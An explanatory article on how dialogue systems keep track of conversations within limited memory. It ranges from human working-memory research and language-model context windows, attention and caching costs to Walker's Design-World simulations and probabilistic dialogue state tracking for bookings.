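# Working memory in dialogue systems: keeping track of a conversation within a limited context window

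## Human working memory and a chatbot's context window

Working memory is the human ability to hold and use a small amount of information for a short time. People rely on it in every conversation, because most of what they say depends on something said a moment earlier. Chatbots, programs that converse in text, also need to keep track of what was said. Those of the 2020s run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model has a context window, the most text it can take into account at once when it writes a reply. Text outside the window has no influence on the reply. Since the 1990s, well before language models became dominant in the field, researchers have studied how dialogue systems should cope with limited memory.

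A short conversation shows what a chatbot has to keep track of. A user asks it to find a restaurant in Leeds for six people on Friday evening, and tells it to show the price of the set menu before booking anything. The chatbot offers an Italian, a Lebanese and a Thai restaurant. The user asks whether the second one can feed a vegan, and the chatbot says it can. Then the user writes "Actually, make that Saturday, and there are five of us now", and a moment later "Good, book it".

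That last message has almost no content of its own. "It" means the Lebanese restaurant, which is named only in the chatbot's list and is linked to "it" by the phrase "the second one". The day is Saturday and the party is five, although the conversation also mentions Friday and six, and only a later message shows that those are out of date. Leeds was mentioned once and still applies. The chatbot should reply with a price rather than a booking because of a condition in the first message. That condition is a side constraint, a standing instruction about how a task may be done. Side constraints are easy to lose because no later message repeats them and they have little to do with the current topic.

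### Working memory in people

In the model of memory that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in 1968, short-term memory is a single store that holds a few things for a few seconds. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974 that it has several parts that work together. Their evidence came largely from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. People did a verbal task and a visual task together nearly as well as either alone, but did noticeably worse with two verbal tasks or two visual ones. If there were only one store, the verbal and visual tasks should have interfered with each other too.

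Baddeley and Hitch therefore proposed separate stores for words and images. The phonological loop holds speech. Its traces fade quickly unless an inner voice repeats them, as when someone mutters "Saturday, five, Saturday, five" while looking for the phone. Two findings support this account. People find lists of similar-sounding words harder to remember than lists of dissimilar ones, while similarity of meaning matters little, so the store seems to work with sounds. Recall also drops when people must say something irrelevant aloud, which occupies the inner voice. The visuo-spatial sketchpad holds images and positions, such as where the second restaurant appeared on the screen.

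The central executive controls both by directing attention. It shifts between tasks, suppresses automatic responses and replaces old information with new. This last function matters most in conversation. When the user changes Friday to Saturday, for example, the executive replaces the old day with the new one. The executive is also the part that psychologists understand least. Later research suggests that it isn't a single system, since its functions vary independently from person to person and brain damage can impair one while sparing another.

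Baddeley added a fourth part, the episodic buffer, in 2000 to explain why some patients with amnesia, who presumably could not form new long-term memories, could still retell a story they had just heard at far greater length than the phonological loop can hold. The buffer has a limited capacity and binds words, images and their order in time into a single episode, with help from long-term memory. Allen, Baddeley and Hitch renamed it the awareness buffer in 2026. Researchers have tested it less than the loop, and its exact functions remain unclear.

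Working memory involves operating on information as well as storing it. Repeating a phone number requires only short-term storage, but repeating it backwards also requires reordering the digits. Following a conversation is much more like the second task.

Human working memory has a small capacity. In 1956, George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, plus or minus two. These items are chunks, or groups that a person recognises as one unit. For example, "Leeds" is one chunk to an adult but five letters to a child who is learning to read. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued for a lower figure of about four chunks, based on experiments in which people could neither rehearse the items nor combine them into bigger chunks. His number is therefore closer to the capacity of working memory itself, while Miller's includes some help from rehearsal and chunking.

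The restaurant conversation is a substantial load by either count. City, day, number of guests, restaurant, vegan guest and price condition make six items, more than Cowan's four. People cope by combining items into one plan, such as "Saturday dinner for five at the Lebanese place", which no longer includes Friday or six guests. Over an hour's conversation, a person also stores a good deal in long-term memory, mostly the gist rather than the wording.

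### One chat request, step by step

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, stay the same throughout a chat. Because the weights don't store the conversation, each new request has to include anything from earlier messages that the model should take into account.

The chat system keeps a transcript of the conversation so far and sends all of it to the model with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the input for each reply consists of the entire previous history plus the user's new message, and the reply then becomes part of the next input. When the user writes "Good, book it", the model receives any instructions from the chatbot's operator, the first message with Leeds, Friday, six and the price condition, the list of three restaurants,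 the question about the vegan guest and its answer, the correction and the reply to it, and finally "Good, book it". The input still contains Friday, with the correction to Saturday further down, so the model has to work out at every turn which day counts.

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word or part of a longer one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.33 tokens per word, or 75 words per 100 tokens. The exact number varies with the text and with how the model splits it.

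The model then writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. The reply therefore takes up room in the window too, as does the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. According to Anthropic's guide, its interface removes this reasoning before the next message, except while the model is in the middle of using a tool, such as a booking service, and still needs it. This saves a lot of space, but any conclusion that the model reached in its reasoning and left out of its reply is then lost. Suppose the model worked out in its reasoning that the set menu has no vegan dish but didn't mention this in its reply. When the user writes "Good, book it", the model would have to work it out again.

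Anthropic calls the context window a "working memory" for the model. Whether the term fits depends on how well models handle outdated information, which experiments can test.

### Attention and the key-value cache

The model uses attention to connect "it" to a restaurant mentioned several messages earlier. Nearly all current language models pass each token through a stack of layers, and in each layer attention adds information from the tokens before it. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query can be thought of as a description of the information to look for, the key as a label for finding the token, and the value as the content the token passes on.

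To process token number t, the layer compares t's query with the key of every token up to and including t. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, so that a large sum means a good match. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that are all positive and add up to one. The layer then adds up the values in those proportions:

weight(t, i) = softmax over i of ( q_t · k_i / √d )

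output(t) = sum over all i ≤ t of weight(t, i) × v_i

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

In a simplified picture, the query of "it" matches the keys of the tokens that name the Lebanese restaurant, and their values are added to the representation of "it". Real models spread this work over many heads and layers, and the match is rarely so clear. Standard attention still covers every earlier token in the window, so it can't miss a message the way a search with the wrong keyword can. But each head's weights add up to one, however long the transcript is, so the price condition from the first message shares that total with everything that came after it.

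The formula also explains why a system can avoid most of the computation. A token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so the key and value of the 300th token are the same whether the text stops at token 301 or continues to token 50,000. The system can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache, which holds one key and one value per layer and head for each token so far. It doesn't need to store queries, because the model uses a token's query only while processing that token. To write the next token of a reply, the model computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token alone and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. Without a cache, a 400-token reply to a 50,000-token transcript would require 400 passes over the whole transcript.

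A provider can also keep the cache between messages. The next request begins with the same text as the last, so only the new part needs processing.

The cache adds no information to the transcript, so if the provider deletes it, the model can compute it again, though this takes time and money. The cache is valid only up to the first change in the text. If one word in the first message changes, every key and value after that word is out of date. Any method that drops, edits or shortens the older part of a transcript therefore forces the model to reprocess everything after the change.

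### The arithmetic of a growing conversation

Suppose each user message takes 100 tokens and each reply takes 400, so that one exchange takes 500 tokens, or about 375 words. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that ran ChatGPT in early 2023, had a context window of 4,096 tokens. After eight exchanges, the transcript holds 4,000 tokens. The ninth message brings it to 4,100, which exceeds the window before the model has begun to reply.

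A window of 1.05 million tokens holds 2,100 such exchanges, or close to 790,000 words. *War and Peace* has about 566,000 words in the English edition that Belcak and colleagues counted. In practice, a conversation can reach the limit a little earlier. OpenAI's reference page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, which a conversation reaches after 1,844 exchanges. The difference of 128,000 tokens is the most that the model may use for one reply.

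Few people will send a chatbot 1,844 messages in one conversation. A window fills mostly with uploaded documents, web pages and tool output. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) quotes Google's advertising, which equates one million tokens with 1,500 pages of text. By that measure, a 100-page report takes up as much room as 133 exchanges.

Resending the transcript makes the total reading grow much faster than the conversation. If the system keeps no cache between messages, then at exchange number n the model has to read the n − 1 earlier exchanges and the new message, and then write its reply, so it processes 500 × n tokens. Over N exchanges the sum is

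500 × N × (N + 1) / 2

and for 100 exchanges that makes 2,525,000 tokens, for a transcript of 50,000. The model has processed the average token about fifty times. Twice as many exchanges mean about four times the work: 200 of them come to just over ten million tokens.

With a cache, the model processes each token once and afterwards only looks up its key and value. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra reflect this saving, at $10 per million input tokens processed from scratch and $1 per million read from the cache. Writing new tokens into the cache costs 25% more than the ordinary input price. Without caching, the hundred exchanges cost $24.85 for input and $2 for the replies, excluding any reasoning. If every request finds the earlier text still in the cache, the input costs about $3.06. OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices for any request above 272,000 input tokens, which this conversation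 would pass at its 545th message. The last message that fits in the context window, number 1,844, would cost about $18 in input without a cache and $1.85 with one.

The saving has a limit. Each new token still has to attend to all the earlier ones, and the cache itself takes up memory on the processors that run the model. Its size follows from what it stores:

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

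The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model whose weights and dimensions Meta published in 2024, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and a number normally takes 2 bytes. So one token, about four characters of text, needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes of cache. The 50,000-token transcript needs 6.6 gigabytes. At the model's full window of 131,072 tokens, the cache for one user's conversation reaches 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the 16 or so that the weights occupy.

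Designers try to reduce each factor in the formula. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 query heads in each layer share 8 key-value heads; without the sharing, the cache would be four times as large. Other models limit how far back some of their layers can attend. In Step 3.7 Flash, one of the models that Belcak and colleagues tested, three out of four layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and every fourth layer attends to everything. The restricted layers store only 512 tokens each, so for a 50,000-token transcript the cache shrinks to roughly a quarter of its full size. Early messages can then affect the reply only through the unrestricted layers.

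Even so, long contexts are expensive. Belcak and colleagues measured how fast three large models with downloadable weights generated text on rented processors, with the cache already in place, and converted the speeds into dollar costs. With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. On a desktop machine, several smaller models took about twice as long per token at the long end of the range as at the short end. Users seldom notice, since providers mostly charge a flat price per token. But the expense gives providers a reason to keep transcripts short even when the window has room for more.

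### Window sizes in late 2026

The main commercial models have converged on context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2 down to the small and cheap Haiku 5.5, with replies of up to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the 1,050,000-token window given above, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same window and input limit, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The figures for Google's newest models come from the press. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports one million tokens for Gemini 4 Neon. The larger Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens shared by input, reasoning and reply, according to 杨 (2026) in the Chinese news item *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. Window sizes vary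 more among models with downloadable weights. In the comparison by Belcak and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 has 200,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B have 256,000, and GLM 5.2 has a million.

These numbers are for the models themselves, and the window a person gets in a chat app can be much smaller. Belcak and colleagues define window size as the most that a service will process at once, whether the model sets the limit or the provider's configuration lowers it. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a window of 500,000 tokens in the ordinary chat app and 200,000 in Cowork, the company's tool for office tasks. In Claude Code, its programming tool, the window can be a million tokens if the user selects that version and, on most plans, turns on extra paid usage.

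Anthropic publishes these differences, but users of Google's Gemini app felt that they had to discover the limits themselves. Google advertises a context window of up to one million tokens for its paid Pro and Ultra plans, but in June 2026 Simons reported complaints that chats lost track of earlier material long before that. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of users describing their own chats, and forgetting can have causes other than a small window. Still, users cannot tell from the advertised limit or the chat on their screen which part of the conversation the model received.

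### When the window is full

Sooner or later a long enough conversation exceeds any window, and then a system can refuse, truncate or compact.

The simplest way to handle a conversation that exceeds the context window is to refuse the request. In a post on Google's cloud forum titled *Token Limit Exceeded Error (400 INVALID_ARGUMENT)*, a developer reported that the service had rejected a request of 202,188 tokens because the limit was 131,072. The developer had expected the models' published limit of 1,048,576. Anthropic's service likewise rejects a request to its older models if the input plus the longest permitted reply would exceed the window. From the Claude 4.5 generation on, it accepts such a request and lets the model write until the window is full, then cuts off the reply and returns a code that gives the reason. Refusal at least loses nothing without notice, but the user has to start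 a new conversation and explain everything again.

Truncation means dropping the oldest part of the transcript so that the rest fits. Anthropic describes it as a rolling "first in, first out" arrangement that chat interfaces can use. The conversation continues without a visible break, which makes truncation both appealing and risky. Suppose the chatbot with the 4,096-token window is handling the Leeds dinner, and the user spends five exchanges on parking and trains after the change to Saturday. "Good, book it" is then the ninth message, the one that no longer fits. The system makes room by dropping the first exchange, which contains Leeds, the list of restaurants and the price condition. The remaining text includes a question about "the second one", a change to Saturday, five people and plenty about parking. The chatbot might ask which restaurant the user means, or it might make one up. It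 can't follow the instruction to show the price first, because that instruction is no longer in the text it receives. Dropping the oldest text first generally suits conversations poorly, since people tend to state the task and its conditions at the start.

Compaction replaces the older part of the transcript with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. Anthropic recommends it to developers for long conversations, and on paid plans its chat app compacts automatically as a conversation nears the limit if the user has code execution switched on. The app also keeps the full history so that Claude can refer to it. The summary then affects which details the next reply takes into account. "The user wants the Lebanese restaurant in Leeds on Saturday, five people, one vegan" is a good summary of the dinner conversation by most standards, but it leaves out the price condition, so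 a chatbot working from it would book without checking the price.

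## Design-World: simulated partners with limited working memory

People often repeat a condition when they suspect the other person has forgotten it. Many theories of conversation from the 1970s and 1980s assumed a listener with a perfect memory, who would learn nothing new from a reminder such as "there are five of us now, remember". On that assumption, speakers should leave out whatever the listener already knows or could infer.

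Marilyn Walker, a computational linguist, compared this rule with five hours of a radio phone-in show about personal finance. In her 1996 paper *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue*, she reports that about 12% of the utterances in the show's 55 conversations were redundant, meaning that they expressed something a speaker had already said or that followed from it. She attributed this to listeners' limited working memory, since they can reason with a fact only while it is there. Walker couldn't tell from recordings what a listener had in mind, so she built Design-World, a simulation in which two artificial agents plan the furnishing of a house by exchanging messages. The experimenter sets the size of the agents' working memory and how much they repeat.

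### Stack and cache

Walker argued against the view in Grosz and Sidner's *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986), which describes what is in focus in a conversation as a stack. Each topic has a "focus space", which holds the things under discussion and the purpose of discussing them. When the speakers open a subtopic, its space goes on top of the stack. When they finish it, that space is removed and the one beneath is on top again. In the restaurant conversation, the question about the vegan guest would put a new space on top of the one for the dinner. Once the chatbot has answered, the dinner's space, with its city, day and price condition, is on top again.

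The stack explains why a pronoun doesn't always refer to the most recent candidate. In one of Grosz and Sidner's examples, a speaker says that John came by and left the groceries, tells some children to stop what they are doing, then continues, "and I put them away after he left". "Them" means the groceries, because the space for the children came off the stack when the scolding ended.

Grosz and Sidner treat this record of attention as a property of the conversation rather than of the people in it, so a topic comes back intact however long the interruption lasted. Walker (1995), in *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure*, challenged this with a call from the radio show. The caller says that his daughter is working. The host interrupts to ask his name, hears that it is Hank and tells him to go ahead, and Hank continues "as well as her uh husband", which is easy to follow. Walker then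 lengthened the interruption by two utterances, in which the host checks the spelling of the name and Hank confirms it. She judged the same continuation hard or even impossible to understand in the longer version, although the stack is in the same state in both.

Another call shows the problem from the speaker's side. The host learns that a caller holds only six-month certificates and advises her to spread the money around. They then discuss her retirement investments for 14 utterances. When the host returns to the certificates, he repeats that he would like them spread out and that they are all six-month ones, adding that he doesn't like putting all his eggs in one basket. If the earlier facts were back on top of the stack, he would not have needed to repeat them.

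Walker proposed a cache instead. In a computer, a cache is a small, fast store in front of a larger and slower main memory. (The key-value cache of a language model is a different thing.) She set its capacity at two or three sentences, or about seven propositions. New items displace old ones, usually those not used recently, though speakers can keep an item they expect to return to. Displaced items stay in main memory, and a listener can retrieve them with some effort and a suitable cue. To draw an inference, a listener needs all its premises in the cache at once, so the host's repetition puts the premise of his argument back in the caller's cache.

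The best evidence for the stack was a set of cases in which a pronoun refers to something mentioned before an intervening topic. Walker found 21 of them in the literature and argued that each contains enough of a cue to retrieve the referent from main memory. In ten, only one earlier candidate matches the pronoun in gender and number. In seven, the verb identifies the referent. For example, in conversations about work on an air compressor, only some parts can be bolted or loosened. In two, repetition of earlier information identifies it, and in the last two the rival candidate was never prominent. Walker said it was premature to draw final conclusions from so few cases.

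Grosz and Gordon (1999), in *Conceptions of Limited Attention and Discourse Focus*, disputed both radio examples. "As well as her uh husband" is a fragment, so a listener needs the wording of the interrupted sentence to complete it. "OK, well, her husband also works" seems much easier to understand after either interruption. In the certificates example, the host may repeat himself to signal which earlier topic he is returning to, and a listener would need that signal under the stack model too. They also pointed out that Walker hadn't specified how the cache selects what to keep or how a listener searches main memory. They asked whether a writer would have to repeat everything from more than five sentences back if five utterances are enough to empty the cache.

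The objection about the fragment is good and considerably weakens the Hank example. Neither side had timed listeners on the two versions, so the disagreement rests on the researchers' own sense of what is easy to follow.

### How the simulated memory works

For Design-World, Walker needed a memory whose size she could set, so she adapted a model from psychology by Landauer (1975). In *Memory Without Organization*, Landauer had asked how much of human memory a store could reproduce without organizing its contents. Unlike Baddeley and Hitch's model, his has no separate short-term store.

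The memory is a three-dimensional grid of storage positions. *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies*, an earlier paper on the simulation, gives its size in Design-World as 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096 positions. A pointer marks the current position, and each new fact is stored there. The pointer then moves at random. In Landauer's simulation, each step changes each of its three coordinates by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and a pointer that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other. Facts that arrive close together in time therefore lie close together in the grid, whatever they are about. Landauer compared the result to a garbage can, where coffee grounds end up next to orange peels because someone threw them out at about the same time.

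To retrieve a fact, the system searches outward from the pointer: first the current position, then all positions one step away, then two, up to a fixed radius. The distance is the number of steps along the three axes added together. Within radius r the search covers

(2r + 1)(2r² + 2r + 3) / 3

positions, which makes 25 for a radius of 2. The formula holds up to a radius of 7 in this grid, because a wider search wraps around and meets itself. Walker compared three ranges of memory, each with two radii:

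| Memory | Radius | Positions within reach | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 63 | 1.5% |
| Low | 4 | 129 | 3.1% |
| Mid | 6 | 377 | 9.2% |
| Mid | 7 | 575 | 14.0% |
| High | 11 | 1,858 | 45.4% |
| High | 16 | 3,521 | 86.0% |

The radius is thus the capacity of working memory. It doesn't fix a number of items, since an agent can reach whatever facts happen to lie nearby. Recent facts usually do, because the pointer hasn't moved far since it stored them. Repeated facts are also easier to find, because each repetition leaves another copy. If n copies lie at random places and the search covers a share a of the grid, the chance of finding at least one is

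1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a radius of 7, an agent's long-run chance of finding a fact is therefore 14% with one stored copy, 26% with two and 70% with eight. The chance is much higher soon after the agent stores the fact.

An agent never erases anything. It forgets a fact when the pointer drifts away from it, and may find it again when the pointer drifts back. If an agent has stored both an old and a new value for the same thing, a search may return either or both.

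Landauer compared the model's forgetting curves for facts presented one, two, four and eight times with data that Hellyer collected from people in 1962. The curves had similar shapes, though Landauer did no formal fitting. Walker writes that a radius of 7 reproduces Hellyer's results. Landauer's plot used a radius of 3 in a smaller grid, 7 positions on a side, but that search covers 18% of the grid, which is not far from the 14% covered by Walker's radius of 7. The model has known gaps, such as not explaining why people remember the first items of a list especially well.

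### Furnishing a house

The two agents must agree on four pieces of furniture for each of two rooms. Each agent has 12 pieces, worth between 10 and 56 points, and both know all the values at the start. They take turns proposing a piece for a room. The partner searches its memory for the value of the proposed piece and for alternatives. It then accepts the proposal, often just by moving on to the next one, or rejects it and proposes something better. It can use only what lies within its search radius. If it finds no alternative, it can accept without knowing the value.

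In a sample dialogue, Bill proposes a green couch for the study and Kim counters with a purple one. Bill answers that the green couch is worth 56 points and proposes it again. Kim had this figure in memory from the start but evidently didn't find it. The agents exchange these messages in a formal notation, which the program also translates into English.

Walker compared four ways of talking. She ran the last three against the first:

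- All-Implicit agents make bare proposals and leave the partner to remember the rest.
- Explicit-Warrant agents state the value of a piece with every proposal.
- A Close-Consequence agent marks the end of each step by stating what follows from it, for example that they have agreed on the green rug and no longer have it to use.
- Matched-Pair-Inference-Explicit agents, when they propose a piece that would match an earlier one, first mention the earlier one.

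She also varied the task. In the standard version, the score is the sum of the values in the plan. A partial plan still scores, and an invalid step, such as using the same rug twice, loses only its own points. A second version requires the agents to agree on the reason for each choice, so both must have its value in working memory. In a third, only pairs of the same colour count, with a bonus of 50 points per pair, and both agents must notice the pair. The two pieces must be in the same room in one variant and in different rooms in the other. In the last version, a single invalid step makes the whole plan worthless.

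Walker scored performance as the value of the plan minus penalties for every message, inference and memory retrieval by both agents. She tested each habit with no penalties, and some also with a high penalty for retrieval (0.01 points per retrieval, 1 per message and 1 per inference) or for messages (10 points per message and none for the rest). At 10 points per message, stating the values of eight pieces lowers the score by at least 80 points, while one finished plan in the standard task was worth 434.

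Because the pointer moves at random, results vary from run to run. Walker therefore simulated 200 dialogues for each strategy in each memory range, or 1,200 per comparison. "Better" and "worse" in the table mean a statistically significant difference from partners who repeat nothing.

| Task | What the agents repeat | Costs | Low memory | Mid memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Value of the piece | None | No difference | No difference | No difference |
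| Standard | Value of the piece | Expensive retrieval | No difference | Better | No difference |
| Standard | Value of the piece | Expensive messages | Worse | No difference | Worse |
| Standard | Piece is used up | None | Worse | No difference | Better |
| Same reasons | Value of the piece | None | Better | Better | Better |
| Same reasons | Value of the piece | Expensive messages | Better | Better | Worse |
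| Pairs in one room | Matching piece | None | Better | No difference | No difference |
| Pairs across rooms | Matching piece | None | Better | Better | Better |
| Pairs across rooms | Matching piece | Expensive messages | Better | Better | Better |
| No invalid steps | Piece is used up | None | No difference | Better | Better |

Walker had expected reminders to help the agents with the least memory, but in the standard task they didn't. She attributes this to the memory that reminders take up. For an agent with a radius of 3 or 4, a message about the value of the couch can push other pieces of furniture out of reach, and having several options helps such an agent more than judging one of them precisely. For the same reason, it did worse when its partner announced which pieces they had used.

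Reminders helped most reliably when the partners had to share a reason or an inference. In one variant of the pairs task, both pieces were in the same room. The agents had chosen the first piece recently, so only those with little memory gained from hearing about it again. In the other variant, the first piece was in the other room, so the agreement was older and agents at every memory level gained. Walker hadn't expected high-memory agents to gain, since they could find the earlier piece for themselves. But they could find several possible pairs, and the two partners might notice different ones. The reminder directed both to the same pair.

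More memory can also lead agents to act on outdated beliefs. When the agents agree on the green rug, the old record that Bill has a green rug stays in the grid beside the new record that he doesn't. An agent with a small radius mostly finds the recent record. An agent with a large radius also finds the older ones, which may be more numerous, and can conclude that the rug is still available. That is why agents with high memory gained from hearing that a piece was gone, even in the forgiving standard task. Walker says it is unclear whether people behave like this, though she often believes she has eggs in the refrigerator when she used them for a quiche the evening before.

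The value of a reminder also depended on how much damage a mistake did. For partners with low working memory, announcing used pieces was harmful in the standard task but had no significant effect when one invalid step ruined the plan. Walker's summary lists the second result as a benefit, but the test statistic was 3.64, below the 3.88 required for significance. A side constraint like the price condition in the restaurant conversation resembles the second task more closely, since a booking that ignores it is wrong even if it fits the rest of the plan.

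Even a tiny penalty for retrieving information from memory could cancel the advantage of a large memory. When each retrieval took a thousandth of a point off the score, all-implicit agents with high memory did about as well in the standard task as those with mid-range memory.

### From simulated agents to real conversation

Walker built Design-World's agents to reason only with what is in working memory, so the simulations can't establish that people do the same. They show when repetition helps if that rule holds. Her independent evidence for the rule comes from the radio corpus. In 24 of 32 utterances that spelled out an inference, the premises had come up within the last two turns, while only 43 of 82 paraphrases repeated something that recent. This fits her account, but people may just tend to draw a conclusion soon after they hear its last premise.

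The agents are simpler than people in other ways too. They share a formal notation and never misunderstand a message. They use no pronouns, so the experiments can't show what makes Hank's remark hard to follow. An agent that gives reminders always gives them, even when its partner still has the fact in working memory. Nobody had measured how people perform on the furniture task, and Walker only assumed they would fall somewhere in the middle of her memory range. She also chose the costs, and she notes that the outcome depends on how they compare with the values of the furniture.

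In the main experiments, both partners had the same amount of memory, unlike a person and a chatbot. Walker's pilot studies suggest that this matters. She tried a strategy in which agents list all the furniture they know of before planning each room. This didn't help when both had the same memory limit, because the list pushed more useful information out of memory. When one partner had no memory limit, it could be worthwhile for the other to state important facts early, before forgetting them.

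Grosz and Gordon accepted that attention is important for explaining pronouns and that human memory is limited. They denied that a small capacity governs attention in conversation, and cited Ericsson and Kintsch, who argue that people draw on well-organised long-term memory as they work. That would explain why people can often resume an interrupted task easily, which a small store alone does not explain.

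Walker's *Centering, Anaphora Resolution, and Discourse Structure* applies the cache to centering, a theory of how speakers keep attention on one person or thing from sentence to sentence and how their choice of pronouns reflects this. The theory originally applied only within a single segment of a conversation. Walker observed that speakers often use a pronoun to refer to something in an earlier segment, and replaced the stack with the cache to cover these cases. Other researchers later turned the cache into a model that could be trained on data, and used it to work out what omitted pronouns refer to.

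## Dialogue state tracking: keeping a booking request up to date

Walker's simulated agents sometimes acted on outdated facts because they never erased anything. A booking system can avoid this mistake by keeping the booking details in a form, separate from the conversation. When the customer changes the date, the system replaces the old date with the new one, and when it searches for a hotel, it reads the form rather than the conversation.

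Researchers call the contents of this form the dialogue state. It consists of slots, such as the area of the hotel, and their values, such as "north". Each slot belongs to a domain, such as hotels, restaurants or trains. Dialogue state tracking means keeping the form correct. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) defines it as inferring the state of a conversation, for example the user's goal, from everything said so far. "State tracking" also has a wider sense. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tests whether models can follow the changing state of several objects.

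### One booking in six messages

Suppose a visitor to Cambridge sends six messages to a booking system, which replies to each one. The visitor first asks for a moderately priced hotel in the north of the city, then adds that it is for two people, for three nights from Friday. In the third message, the visitor asks for an Italian restaurant "in the same area", and in the fourth, for a table for both of them at 19:30 on "the evening we arrive". The fifth message is "Sorry, we can't get there until Saturday", and the last is "Fine, please book both". The table gives the correct state after each message, leaving out the names of the hotel and the restaurant.

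| Slot | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel area | north | north | north | north | north | north |
| Hotel price | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Hotel guests | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hotel day | – | Friday | Friday | Friday | Saturday | Saturday |
| Hotel nights | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restaurant food | – | – | Italian | Italian | Italian | Italian |
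| Restaurant area | – | – | north | north | north | north |
| Restaurant guests | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Restaurant day | – | – | – | Friday | Saturday | Saturday |
| Restaurant time | – | – | – | 19:30 | 19:30 | 19:30 |

Most values carry over from one message to the next. The third message is harder because the tracker has to look up the hotel's area and enter it for the restaurant. In the fifth, the visitor mentions neither booking, but both dates change because the table is for the evening of arrival.

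Errors carry over in the same way. If the tracker misses "the same area", the restaurant's area stays empty from the third message to the last. The system then searches the whole city and may book a table on the far side of it. The visitor has no reason to mention the area again, so later messages don't correct the record. If the tracker changes only the hotel's date after the fifth message, the form looks complete, but the table is for the evening before the visitors arrive.

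### Tracking with probabilities

Until the early 2010s, spoken dialogue systems were used mostly in call centres, and speech recognisers got 15% to 30% of the words wrong in many everyday settings. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews a method for coping with these errors. The system keeps a probability for every possible dialogue state, rather than a single value for each slot. These probabilities make up the belief state.

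The method treats a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one and on the system's latest action. The process is partially observable because the system receives the recogniser's output but never the user's actual intention. It is a decision process because the system chooses an action at each turn, and designers attach rewards to the outcomes so that it can learn which actions work. After each user message, the system updates its belief with this formula:

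b_new(s′) = η × P(o | s′, a) × sum over all s of [ P(s′ | s, a) × b_old(s) ]

Here s is a possible state before the message, s′ a possible state after it, a the system's last action and o the recogniser's output. The sum is the probability of s′ before the system takes the new message into account, and it allows for the user having changed plans. P(o | s′, a) is the probability of that output if s′ is the true state. The factor η scales the probabilities of the possible new states so that they add up to one.

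Suppose the visitor phones instead of writing. The system gives Friday a probability of 0.90, and Saturday and Sunday 0.05 each. The caller says "make that Saturday", but the recogniser returns "Sunday". Assume that callers keep the same day with probability 0.8 and switch to each of the other two with probability 0.1. The recogniser returns "Sunday" with probability 0.6 when the caller wants Sunday, 0.3 when the caller wants Saturday and 0.05 when the caller wants Friday.

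| Day | Old belief | Prediction | Chance of "Sunday" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0.90 | 0.730 | 0.05 | 0.0365 | 0.23 |
| Saturday | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.30 | 0.0405 | 0.26 |
| Sunday | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.60 | 0.0810 | 0.51 |

For Saturday, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.135. The three products sum to 0.158, and dividing each by 0.158 gives the new belief.

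A system that stored only the recogniser's best guess would now have Sunday on its form and no record of Saturday. The belief state gives Sunday only a 51% chance, so a well-designed system would ask again before booking. If the caller repeats "Saturday" and the system recognises it correctly, a second update with the same error rates puts Saturday at 53% and Sunday at 43%. If that happens again, Saturday rises to 69%. If the system had asked "Did you say Sunday?", a "no" would also be evidence against Sunday.

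Computing this exactly is impractical for a real system. Ten slots with ten values each make ten billion states, and the update has to sum over all of them for every new state. Some systems therefore keep only a list of the most likely states. Others track slots separately or in small groups, which ignores many links between slots, such as the one between the two dates in the Cambridge booking.

### Tests and scores

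The first Dialog State Tracking Challenge, in 2013, gave researchers a shared test. According to slides by TALEP (2022), a French research group on language technology, the organisers released transcribed and labelled conversations with baseline trackers and scoring tools. Each later round explored a new aspect of the problem. From the sixth round on, the series used the broader name Dialog System Technology Challenges.

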